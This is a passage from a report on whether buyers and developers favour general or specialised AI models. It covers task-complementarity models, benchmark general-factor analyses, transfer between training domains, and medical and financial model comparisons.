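Mixing the two values hurts the small markets. If five tasks are worth 40 each and five are worth 20 each, specialists take the first five. A general model would earn only 90 from the other five, too little to cover its cost of 150, so nobody builds it and the small markets get no product. Without specialists, a general model would have served all ten tasks and made a profit of 120.

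Buyers who also care about price give the general model a better chance. On a task worth 40, they value the specialist at 40 and the general model at 36, so the specialist can charge at most 4 more. The specialist needs 30 to cover its training. If running costs are negligible, the general model's developer can keep specialists out of all ten markets by charging just under 26 per task, and still make a profit of almost 110.

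The experiment in *Economy of Minds* (2026) is closer to a market in which the best product wins. AI agents bid in auctions to control steps in answering financial questions. The researchers added a generalist that could use all four tools, which searched company filings, searched the web, read web pages and retrieved information. Specialised agents continued to win many of the auctions, and the generalist did not take over.

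The paper's explanation is that the generalist's limited prompt (its written instructions) had to cover many requirements, such as checking figures and covering the right dates, while a specialist's prompt could focus on one. This is evidence that focus helps, but writing different instructions costs far less than training different models. A firm could therefore get much of this benefit by giving one general-purpose model ten sets of instructions.

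### When one weak step spoils the work

So far, this report has assumed that buyers pay for each task separately. But many buyers pay for a finished product that depends on several tasks, as Kremer (1993) describes in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction. Clothes with slight flaws sell at half price, and a company with an excellent product can fail because of bad marketing.

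In Kremer's model the qualities of the tasks multiply. Leaving out capital and treating the number of tasks as fixed, output is proportional to

q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the share of the product's value that remains, on average, after someone performs that task. A q of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of making the product worthless or a certain loss of 5% of its value.

In Kremer's model, task scores multiply, so an AI system that scores 0.99 on nine of a job's ten tasks and 0.5 on the other delivers about 46% of the full value. Raising the nine high scores to 1 would increase this to 50%, while raising the low score to 0.9 would increase it to 82%. More copies of the same system would not necessarily help, because the model assumes that quantity cannot replace quality. For example, two mediocre advertising writers cannot replace one good one.

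Closing the gap is worth much less if the rest of the work is poor. If the other nine scores were 0.7, raising the weakest from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase delivered value only from 2% to 3.6%. Kremer concluded that firms with skilled workers in most tasks will pay the most for skill in the remaining one. This could help explain why secretaries at major law firms earn more than those at local ones. Similarly, buyers should become more willing to pay for a missing ability as AI gets better at everything around it.

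This changes how a developer should divide its effort. In the earlier illustration, coding, legal work and poetry earned money separately, and the best division of 21 units of effort was 16, 4 and 1. If one customer needed all three for a single product, and its value depended on their qualities multiplied together, the best division would be 7 units for each.

However, the buyer wants a system that can do all of a particular job, which requires much less than all-round intelligence. A system for company acquisitions may need to read contracts, check figures and write to clients, but no buyer will pay extra for it to diagnose skin conditions as well.

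### When a person can fill the gap

A buyer can also leave the weak task to an employee. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends Kremer's theory to this situation, and *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, by Alex Imas and a co-author, explains the model step by step. In the model, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the time spent on it. The firm can rent a machine that performs any task at a fixed quality θ, which leaves the worker more time for the others.

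For example, a worker spends two hours on each of four tasks and achieves a quality of 1 on all of them, so output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If machines take two of the tasks and do them at quality θ, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others and reach a quality of 2. Output becomes 4θ², which is more than before as long as the machines do their tasks more than half as well as the worker did (θ > 0.5).

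So a firm may get good value from a narrow system and an employee who covers its weaknesses. If machines did all four tasks at a quality of 1, output would fall from 4 back to 1, though the firm would save the wage. The effect is probably smaller in practice than in the model, because few tasks keep getting better in proportion to the time someone spends on them. Still, a gap that a capable employee can fill may be much less urgent than the O-ring example suggests.

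Imas and a co-author point out that firms have a particular reason to automate a worker's last remaining task. If automating a task costs $10 million and the worker has 19 others, the firm must still employ someone to do them. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the entire wage. The two therefore worry more about truck drivers and warehouse workers, whose jobs have few core tasks, than about management consultants.

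Their example also limits the argument for generality. A system that only drives could complete the automation of long-haul trucking, so the money for closing the last gap would go to a specialized system. A consultant's job has more gaps and needs a broader system, but the firm has less reason to invest in closing any one of them.

*Workflows and Automation* finds a similar pattern for a different reason. People often get better at one task by doing related ones. Automating the first few related tasks may add little, because workers keep doing some of the automated tasks to stay good at the others. Automating the rest adds more, since the firm can then make full use of the machines.

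### Gaps that interrupt a chain

Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the position of a gap also matters. They describe a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, analyses it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI can do the three middle steps in succession, which they call a chain, the data scientist needs to check only the draft.

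Suppose each of the five steps takes a person an hour, so the whole task takes five hours by hand, and each check of AI's work takes half an hour. If AI reliably handles the middle three steps, the person spends two hours on the first and last steps and half an hour checking, or 2.5 hours in total. If AI cannot do the analysis, the person must do it and check AI's work twice, once on the data and once on the draft, which brings the total to four hours. The ability to analyse data therefore saves another 1.5 hours, although the analysis takes only an hour by hand.

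A firm may give AI a step that a person would do better, because returning the work to a person would interrupt the chain of automated steps and require another check. An ability that few customers would buy on its own can therefore be valuable if it connects two others. The gains can also arrive suddenly, because improving a weak ability may change nothing until it is reliable enough for the firm to trust a longer chain.

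Demirer and colleagues tested these ideas by combining lists of tasks in American occupations with ratings of what AI can do and data on how people use Anthropic's models. AI did consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance. It was also more likely to do a given kind of step when it did the neighbouring ones. People used AI for a smaller share of the steps when those suited to it were scattered through the work.

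The occupational data did not give the order of tasks, so the researchers generated one with a language model. They also found patterns consistent with the theory in a set of business processes whose order practitioners had documented. The evidence concerns use rather than prices. It points to demand for neighbouring abilities within a workflow, which either a broad model or a specialist in that workflow could meet.

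### Gaps that users cannot see

An employee can cover for a model's weakness only if someone knows where it is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a model's knowledge to a bridge whose pylons are tasks it can answer correctly. Between pylons, the model's answers are guesses based on nearby tasks, and longer gaps are riskier.

Suppose the bridge alternates between gaps of 2 metres and 8 metres. The average gap is 5 metres, but 80% of the distance someone crosses is over the long gaps. The average gap that person experiences is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A user who can tolerate an average of 6 metres would be right to refuse the bridge, even though the ordinary average is under that limit. If the pylons are scattered at random, the experienced average is twice the ordinary one.

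Doubling the number of pylons reduces the gaps to 1 and 4 metres and the experienced average to 3.4 metres, so the same user would now accept the bridge. The long gaps still make up 80% of its length. Similarly, a more capable model can become worth buying while its abilities remain just as uneven relative to one another.

Gans also considers a user who can see the pylons. That user can rely on the model over the short gaps and do something else at the long ones, so the original bridge is useful without any new pylons. A developer might therefore win over a cautious buyer by giving accurate warnings of likely errors instead of training the missing abilities, and some apparent demand for generality may be demand for predictability. Gans finds that such warnings become less valuable once the model is good enough for people to use without them.

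### Weak links across an economy

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to national growth. They assume that tasks are complements, so more of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. In a simple version with two tasks,

Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂)

where Y is total output and Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. If Y₁ is 100 and Y₂ is 1, output is 0.99. An infinite amount of the first task would raise it only to 1. Doubling the second would raise it to 1.96.

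Jones and Tonetti estimate what would have happened if American businesses had kept improving their machines after 1950 but had never used them for additional tasks. About 87% of the growth in productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. If the estimate is accurate, it is strong evidence that extending automation to more tasks has mattered more than improving it on the same ones. But the figures are preliminary, and they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks businesses automated each year, a measurement they call "heroic".

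Combine harvesters, welding robots and office software each automated a different kind of work, so their history does not show that one machine should do everything. An economy can become broadly automated through many narrow purchases, without any buyer paying for all-round intelligence.

The largest gains may still require abilities that today's systems lack. In the simulation where AI continues past patterns, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, while in the one where the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, once machines have taken over the last tasks that limit output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly expects large gains to wait until AI can do the vast majority of these tasks. No single customer would receive all of that benefit, so buyers may offer much less for closing the last gaps than it would be worth to the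 economy.

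## Whether abilities rise together and training carries over

If a capability gap closes as models improve at other things, nobody has to pay to close it. Some researchers compare test scores across many models to see whether those that are good at one kind of task are usually good at the rest. Others train a model in a single field and measure how its abilities in other fields change.

### How to extract a general factor

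In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general ability influenced all the scores. Whatever its cause, this statistical pattern is called a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. In people it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

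The same calculation works for AI models. Suppose four models take a coding test and a law test, each marked out of 100.

| Model | Coding | Law | Total | Coding minus law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 100 | −20 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 160 | 0 |

A model's total and difference together contain all the information in its two scores. We can measure how much each varies by squaring every model's distance from the average and adding up the squares. The totals average 100, so their squared distances are 3,600, 0, 0 and 3,600, which add up to 7,200. The differences average 0, and their squares add up to 800. The total therefore accounts for 7,200 of the combined 8,000, or 90% of the variation, and is the general factor in this table.

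With more tests, statisticians use principal component analysis. They put the tests on a common scale and find the weighted total that captures as much of the variation as possible, which they call the first component. The second component is the combination that captures most of what remains. If every pair among K tests has the same positive correlation r, the first component's share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

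The correlation in the table is 0.8, so the formula gives 90% for two tests. Ten unrelated tests would give 10%, and ten tests correlated at 0.5 would give 55%.

Models B and C have the same total score, but one is clearly better at law and the other at coding. Models can differ in ways that matter to a buyer even when the general factor is very large.

### How large the factor is

Epoch AI ran this analysis on tests created since 2023 and on models with at least eight scores. The first component captured about half the variance in scores. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Many models had never been run on many of the tests, so the analyst filled in the missing scores with estimates from similar cases. This may have made the scores look more regular than they are.

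The second component was much smaller than the first, and only just larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were strong at computer tasks but weak at advanced mathematics and images, which fits Anthropic's focus on coding. The top five models on this component were all from Anthropic, and the bottom five were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI also publishes a single capability score for each model, using a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out. They assume that a model's score on a test depends on one number for the model and two for the test:

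score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 2, a model one unit more capable should score 88%.

The researchers fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. On tests with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation, even though it gives each model only one number. Some of its errors had a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software bugs and worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

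Another way to measure agreement is to compare how two tests rank the models. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Across 17 tests, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. A model's rank on one test therefore predicts its rank on a test in another category almost as well as its rank on a test in the same category.

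In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) studied a larger sample of 156 models on ten widely used tests. They used factor analysis, a related method that separates what the tests share from what is specific to each. A single factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every test's loading on it (roughly, its correlation with it) was above 0.76. Krakauer cites a 2024 analysis by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac that found a share of about 66% across 591 models. Ilić and Gignac called the result achievement rather than intelligence, much as Chollet would, because the tests measure what models can do and not how fast they learn.

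The choice of tests affects how general the factor looks. Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that the standard tests mostly measure the same thing, so they gave ten models tasks from neuropsychology. The models' average scores across these tasks had a correlation of 0.86 with their general standing. But the correlation was only 0.09 for one task, choosing the missing picture in a grid of patterns, on which people average about 81%. Ten models are too few to measure such a correlation precisely, but the contrast suggests that the general factor partly reflects which abilities people have chosen to test.

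### Old models and new models

Most of these analyses mix models from different years, which makes abilities look more closely connected. Suppose four models from 2023 score (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20) and (40, 40) on coding and law. The two scores are uncorrelated. They are also uncorrelated among four models from 2026 that score 40 points higher on both. But across all eight models, the correlation is 0.8 and the first component explains 90% of the variance, as in the earlier example, only because developers improved both abilities between 2023 and 2026.

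Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own figures. One of its tests covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, a period short enough that some of them can rank differently on different tests.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time, using 19 models with complete scores on five tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, coding and graduate science. The first component initially accounted for 90% of the variance. He then fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component's share dropped to 77%, and every pair of tests was still positively correlated. A straight line cannot remove the whole effect if progress speeds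 up or slows down, but time alone is unlikely to explain the factor.

Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed a large set of results from open models (those anyone can download) and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a stand-in for size. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) similarly found, across more than 4,000 open models and six tests, that its general factor rose strongly and consistently with the number of parameters. Larger models also did better on a test of broad knowledge than the general factor predicted, but size brought almost no such extra gain on two tests of difficult reasoning.

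### Whether the factor is shrinking

Krakauer also analysed each period separately, using four tests that covered general knowledge, arithmetic, competition mathematics and coding.

| Period | Models | First component's share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He attributes the peak of 92% to the leading developers all using the same approach at the time, training larger models on more text. In the last period, developers released reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. These models did especially well on difficult mathematics and science, so scores on different tests no longer rose together.

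The drop to 64% is weak evidence, as Krakauer warns. The last period has only four models, which is too few for the significance test he used elsewhere and means that chance has a large effect on the correlations. The best models had also come close to full marks on some of these tests, and once nearly every model passes a test, the small differences that remain are mostly noise. That would lower the correlations even if abilities were as closely connected as before.

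The earlier part of the decline is a little more convincing. On five tests, with seven models in each period, the share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. But a single factor was still statistically significant in both periods, and a second factor was not significant in any period that could be tested.

Krakauer also argues that the general factor hides trade-offs. When he removed it from the scores, seven of the ten pairs of tests were negatively correlated, and the average correlation was −0.24. He takes this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. However, much of the negative correlation follows from the arithmetic of removing a shared factor. In the first table, subtracting each model's average of coding and law leaves model B 10 points down on coding and 10 up on law, and model C the reverse. With only two tests, the remaining scores must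 have a correlation of −1, whatever the models are like. With five tests of nearly equal weight, the average correlation must be close to −0.25, which is about what he found.

The correlations that remain after he removes the factor are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates with graduate science at 0.59, and school arithmetic with coding at 0.53. Models therefore seem to differ in how well they reason through hard problems and, somewhat separately, in how reliably they carry out familiar procedures.

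Hardy and colleagues found more direct evidence of a trade-off. Open models trained to follow instructions did much better than expected on a test of that skill, but tended to do worse on MuSR, a test of loosely structured reasoning over stories. The effect on MuSR varied a good deal between samples of questions. Developers who trained their models this way may also have differed from others in ways the researchers could not observe.

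### One ability or many

The general factor could come from one underlying ability, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, or from separate work on many abilities that customers want, which it calls the "contingent" world. Language models seemed to fit the deep world when they first became popular, because training on largely unselected web text let them overtake specialised models at one language task after another.

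Earlier AI often fitted the contingent world. AlphaGo played Go better than any person and could do nothing else.

The two worlds can produce exactly the same table. Suppose a model's score on each test is

score = a × g + e

where g is the same for all tests, a is how much it matters for this test and e is everything else. In a deep world, g is the model's underlying ability. In a contingent world, g could be the developer's budget. A company with twice as much money can buy twice as much practice in coding, law and science, and its models will then do better at all of them. If a, g and e have the same values in both worlds, so does every correlation, and no analysis of the scores could tell the two worlds apart.

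There may be no single ability that all the tests share, an objection the psychologist Godfrey Thomson made to Spearman in 1916. For example, a contract test might require reading and planning, a tax test reading and calculating, and a scheduling test calculating and planning. Each pair of tests shares one skill, but no skill is needed for all three. If the three skills are unrelated, vary equally and count equally in each test, every correlation between tests is 0.5 and the first component accounts for 67% of the variance.

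The findings about size somewhat support the deep world, since a developer can enlarge a model without doing separate work on law or chemistry. But developers usually train larger models on more text too, which includes more law and chemistry.

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that no developer has trained for, and checking whether the general factor predicts the scores. The picture puzzles from neuropsychology come close to this. But outsiders do not know what leading models were trained on, so they cannot be sure what is unusual for them. An experiment avoids this problem by training copies of one model on different things and comparing the results.

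### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers often use mathematics for these experiments because a program can check the answers. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model that had not been post-trained, only on mathematics problems. Some copies learned to imitate solutions from a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table gives their scores in percent. The imitation column shows the copy that learned from long, reasoned solutions.

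| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
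| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics improved every ability in the table, though only slightly for medical questions and following instructions. Imitation raised the mathematics score almost as much, but made the model worse at coding and far worse at following instructions. The researchers also examined more than 20 reasoning models from other developers. Those trained by reinforcement learning consistently carried their gains over to other tasks better, and many trained by imitation got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. Negative transfer, on which much of the case for specialised systems rests, therefore depends on the training method as well as on which tasks are combined.

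The average gain outside mathematics can overstate how well training carries over. On the four tests of other kinds of reasoning (coding, science, planning and medicine), the average rose from 30.2% to 51.0% with reinforcement learning. The planning test accounted for two-thirds of that gain, and without it the average rose from 36.6% to 46.2%. The planning score rose from 10.7% to over 65% after training on something else, which suggests that the original model could already plan to some extent but often failed to give its answer in the required form.

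Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, got less encouraging results with a smaller and older model, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding or logic puzzles, then tested it on all three. Training on mathematics raised its average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1% but lowered its average coding score from 67.5% to 60.6%. Its score rose from 70.1% to 82.0% on one coding test, HumanEval, but fell from 64.8% to 39.2% on another, MBPP.

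Training on a narrower task did more harm. In the number game Countdown, a player must combine a set of numbers to reach a target. Practice at the game raised the model's score on it from 1% to 77%, but cut its average coding score by more than half, to 29.6%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a version of Qwen2.5-7B that already had post-training, its coding score fell only from 72.9% to 70.5%.

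Practice at coding lowered the untrained version's score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 56.4% to 50.8%, but raised the other version's from 69.0% to 72.0%. Li and colleagues found from the untrained version's answers that it had picked up rigid habits from the coding exercises and often answered other questions in a form the marking program could not read. It may therefore have kept some of the ability it seemed to lose, but that would not have helped a customer whose software had to read the answers.

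Training on logic puzzles about who is lying and who is telling the truth improved math scores more than the puzzles' subject might suggest. The initially untrained version's MATH500 score rose to 68.4%. Its AIME score rose from 10% to 20%, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gain is three more correct answers.

### Which fields gain from the others

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) covered more fields in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, with exercises in mathematics, coding, science, logic, reading data tables and what they call simulation, in which a model works out what a piece of code will do without running it. They trained copies of a model on 3,000 exercises from one field at a time and tested each copy on all six. The patterns were very similar for models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

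Training the model on other subjects readily improved its mathematics, coding and science, but its performance on logic, simulation and tables improved very little unless it was trained on those fields directly. The researchers attribute this to pretraining, which included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any training in reasoning could bring that knowledge out. Pretraining included much less of the other three, so the model still had to learn them.

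They tested this explanation by giving models many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem only 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts. If an untrained model catches up given enough attempts, training has mainly made existing successes more frequent. On AIME, the smaller untrained model had caught up with the trained one by 64 attempts. On zebra puzzles, in which the solver combines clues to work out who lives in which house, the trained models solved problems that the untrained ones did not, which supports the idea that training had taught them something new.

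Test difficulty also mattered. Practice in other fields helped with easy coding and mathematics tests, but much less with hard ones such as AIME and LiveCodeBench. It did almost nothing for ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the original model had scored very low.

Training on harder problems could even be worse for other fields. Cheng and colleagues compared training on a full range of mathematics problems with training on mostly hard ones. The hard problems raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the model then scored only 73.1% on HumanEval, an easy coding test, compared with 82.3% after training on the full range. The two versions scored almost the same on a harder coding test. A developer that chooses problems to win a mathematics competition may therefore lose some of the benefit that mathematics training has for other fields.

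Later studies confirm that transfer is uneven but disagree about some fields. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found that practising mathematics was the most useful and improved performance in every other field tested.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports guaranteed minimums for accuracy, which are not directly comparable with ordinary test scores. Practising mathematics helped general reasoning most, raising its guaranteed minimum by 25.9 points. But mathematics gained little or nothing from practice in other fields, the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues found. Writing database queries in SQL was the most isolated skill. It gained little from such practice, and practising it lowered the minimum for mathematics by 4 points.

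Developers could use such measurements to choose what to train on. An earlier example with two weights showed that a training step for one task helps another if the best directions for the two are similar. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that estimates this similarity during training and favours fields whose training steps also suit the others. A developer that considers only how fast a model improves in each field can train too much on a field that is easy to learn from but helps with little else.

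All these experiments used fairly small open models, mostly from the Qwen family, whose initial training included a lot of mathematics and code. Cheng and colleagues cite studies in which Qwen models got better at mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. This effect was much weaker in other families. The results for mathematics and coding may therefore overstate how much a model initially trained on different data would gain. None of the experiments tested the far larger models that leading companies sell.

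### Conversation and other work that is hard to check

Most paid office work has no answer that a simple program can check. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on mathematics also improves its open-ended conversation, and vice versa. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each. One copy was trained on mathematics, with rewards for correct answers. Another was trained on conversation, with rewards from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

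| Test | Before training | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024–2026) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

The conversation score is the percentage of cases in which a judging model preferred the copy's answer to a reference answer, adjusted for length. Training on conversation produced 93% of the gain on MATH500 that training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics produced only 45% of the gain in conversation that training on conversation did. The earlier illustration of how developers divide their effort assumed that half of the effort spent on other abilities carried over, which is close to the 45% but far below the 93%.

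The two copies differed both in what they practised and in what earned a reward, so Yin and colleagues also varied these separately. The conversation score was still only 34.3% when the reward model scored mathematics answers, and 35.1% when a checking program scored answers to questions from many subjects. Another group's model had practised on 46 times as many of these multi-subject questions but scored only 30.3%. Conversation improved most when the model practised open-ended requests and was scored on the quality of its whole answer.

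About 1,000 training prompts were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and coding, while conversation kept improving as the researchers added more. This fits the idea that a little training brings out abilities the model already has, but good conversation needs training of its own.

The coding gain is larger than in the earlier experiments. Yin and colleagues checked whether the training had only taught the model to format its answers properly. On MATH500, only 1.8% of the original model's answers were poorly formatted, and most of the improvement came from fewer reasoning errors. They did not report the same breakdown for coding. Their imitation experiments agree with those of Huan and colleagues. Training the model to copy 5,000 mathematics solutions cut its graduate science score from 43.4% to 10.1%, and even its MATH500 score fell.

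### Practising several fields together

A developer that cannot rely on transfer can train one model on several fields at once, and the experiments suggest that this often works. Cheng and colleagues trained a model on all six of their sets of 3,000 exercises, and it did about as well in each field as a copy trained only on that field, and sometimes better. The combined model cost more to train because it used six times as many exercises, but the fields showed little sign of interfering with one another. The researchers caution that this might change with a larger and more varied set.

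Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics prompts with conversation, keeping the amount of training constant and using the reward model for both. The MATH500 score hardly changed, going from 78.8% to 78.6%, while the conversation score rose from 34.3% to 54.0%. That was still 7 points below the copy trained only on conversation.

In the experiments by Li and colleagues, mixing in ordinary mathematics problems prevented most of the damage from training on the number game Countdown. The untrained version of their model averaged 64.2% on coding after practising both, compared with 29.6% after Countdown alone, but its Countdown score was 53.8% instead of 76.6%. A developer whose customers wanted only the game would have done better to train on Countdown alone, while one that also sold a coding product would have had good reason to accept the lower Countdown score.

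## How specialised and general systems compare on quality and cost

Retraining copies of one model isolates the effect of the training, but buyers choose between finished products that also differ in age, size and price. A specialist can therefore win or lose for reasons unrelated to its focus. A cheaper system than the best one often does the job well enough. Many products sold as specialists are general-purpose models that a company has adapted, so their success is partly evidence for the value of breadth.

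### Finance and medicine in 2023

In March 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial data and news, described its own financial language model in *BloombergGPT* (2023). Bloomberg trained the 50-billion-parameter model on general text as well as company filings, press releases, news and its own private data. *A Comprehensive Survey on Integrating Large Language Models with Knowledge-Based Methods* (2025) reports that Bloomberg tested it on five public financial tasks, 12 internal ones and 42 general ones. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reports that the model beat others of similar size, and was far ahead at judging whether financial text was positive or negative. Much larger general models still did better overall.

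OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month. Although GPT-4 was not built for finance, within months it had beaten BloombergGPT on several public tests, including judging sentiment and answering questions about company reports. GPT-4 was a much stronger model to begin with, so the financial training may still have improved BloombergGPT. But BloombergGPT's lead over general models of its own size was worth little once customers could buy a better model.

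Specialised and general systems were more closely matched in medicine. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) compared GPT-4 with specialist models such as Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned on medical material. The researchers left GPT-4's weights unchanged and changed only how they prompted it, using a method they called Medprompt.

*From Medprompt to o1* (2024) describes the three parts of Medprompt. For each new question, a program finds similar questions with known answers and adds them to the prompt. The prompt also includes reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for those examples, which encourages it to reason in the same way. GPT-4 then answers the question several times with the options in a different order, and the program combines the answers. This reduces the effect of any bias towards a particular position, such as option A.

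GPT-4 with Medprompt got the best results to date on all nine medical tests. On MedQA, which uses questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, it made 27% fewer errors than the best specialist model, or roughly 10 wrong answers in 100 instead of 14, and scored above 90% for the first time. *OpenMedLM* later found that prompting could also beat medical training among open models.

Med-PaLM 2 was adapted from a general model, PaLM 2. The comparison was therefore between two ways of adapting a general model, and the cheaper one performed better.

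### Medical models since then

General models have kept most of their lead. *BRIDGE* (2025), which tests models on text from real clinical practice, found that most medical versions did worse than their general counterparts. It attributes this partly to the outdated models they were built on and partly to training data drawn mainly from published research instead of patient records. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* also found that most medical models were no better than several general ones. It warns that this is not evidence against medical training, because the models also differed in generation and scale.

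MedGemma, which Google adapted from its general Gemma 3 models, has done better. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of models on 3,076 medical questions, the 27-billion-parameter version beat two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. The 4-billion-parameter version beat three of five small models from other developers. The strongest model in the comparison still scored about 95% on MedQA, compared with 87% for human experts.

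A specialised model's average score can hide important differences between tasks. MedGemma averaged 78.5% on *PsychiatryBench*, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and MedGemma beat nearly every general model at classifying specific disorders. But it scored 81.7% on writing management plans and 87.7% on linked series of questions, while the best general models reached about 96% on such open-ended work. A clinic might therefore choose MedGemma for diagnostic codes but probably not for treatment plans.

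MedGemma's main attraction is its low cost. Google's own evaluation, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, puts the computing cost of the 4-billion-parameter version at 1/500 that of the most expensive model it compared. It also reports that MedGemma lost only a little of Gemma's general ability. Larger models often did better, but a hospital with millions of routine images may not need the best model for every one.

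### Opposite results for clinical assistants

Doctors mostly use products that combine a model with search, sources and instructions, and two studies have reached opposite conclusions about these.

In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued that general models were better than specialised clinical tools. *Nature Medicine* published a later version, which compared GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI (TechTarget, *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*). Gemini scored 97.4% on licensing exam questions, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence. GPT scored 88.0% on realistic health conversations, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence (EMARKETER, *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician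 tests*). The general models also did better on real questions from physicians. One of the journal's reviewers thought the first version had "fundamental flaws" in its design and conclusions (*Peer Review File*).

*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse. It used 620 questions that doctors had put to OpenEvidence in June 2026. For each question, a doctor in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them. Doctors rated OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons, less accurate in 15%, and about equal in the rest. Averaged across comparisons with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenEvidence's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points for accuracy and 39 points for the quality of its sources.

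OpenEvidence ran the survey, although the researchers were independent of the company. It emailed 12,000 doctors, but only 149 completed the evaluation. Doctors tended to rate longer answers as more accurate, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. That helps explain GPT-5.5's poor result, but not OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as OpenEvidence's. The general models could search the web but had little medical prompting, so a hospital that tuned its prompts might get better answers from them.

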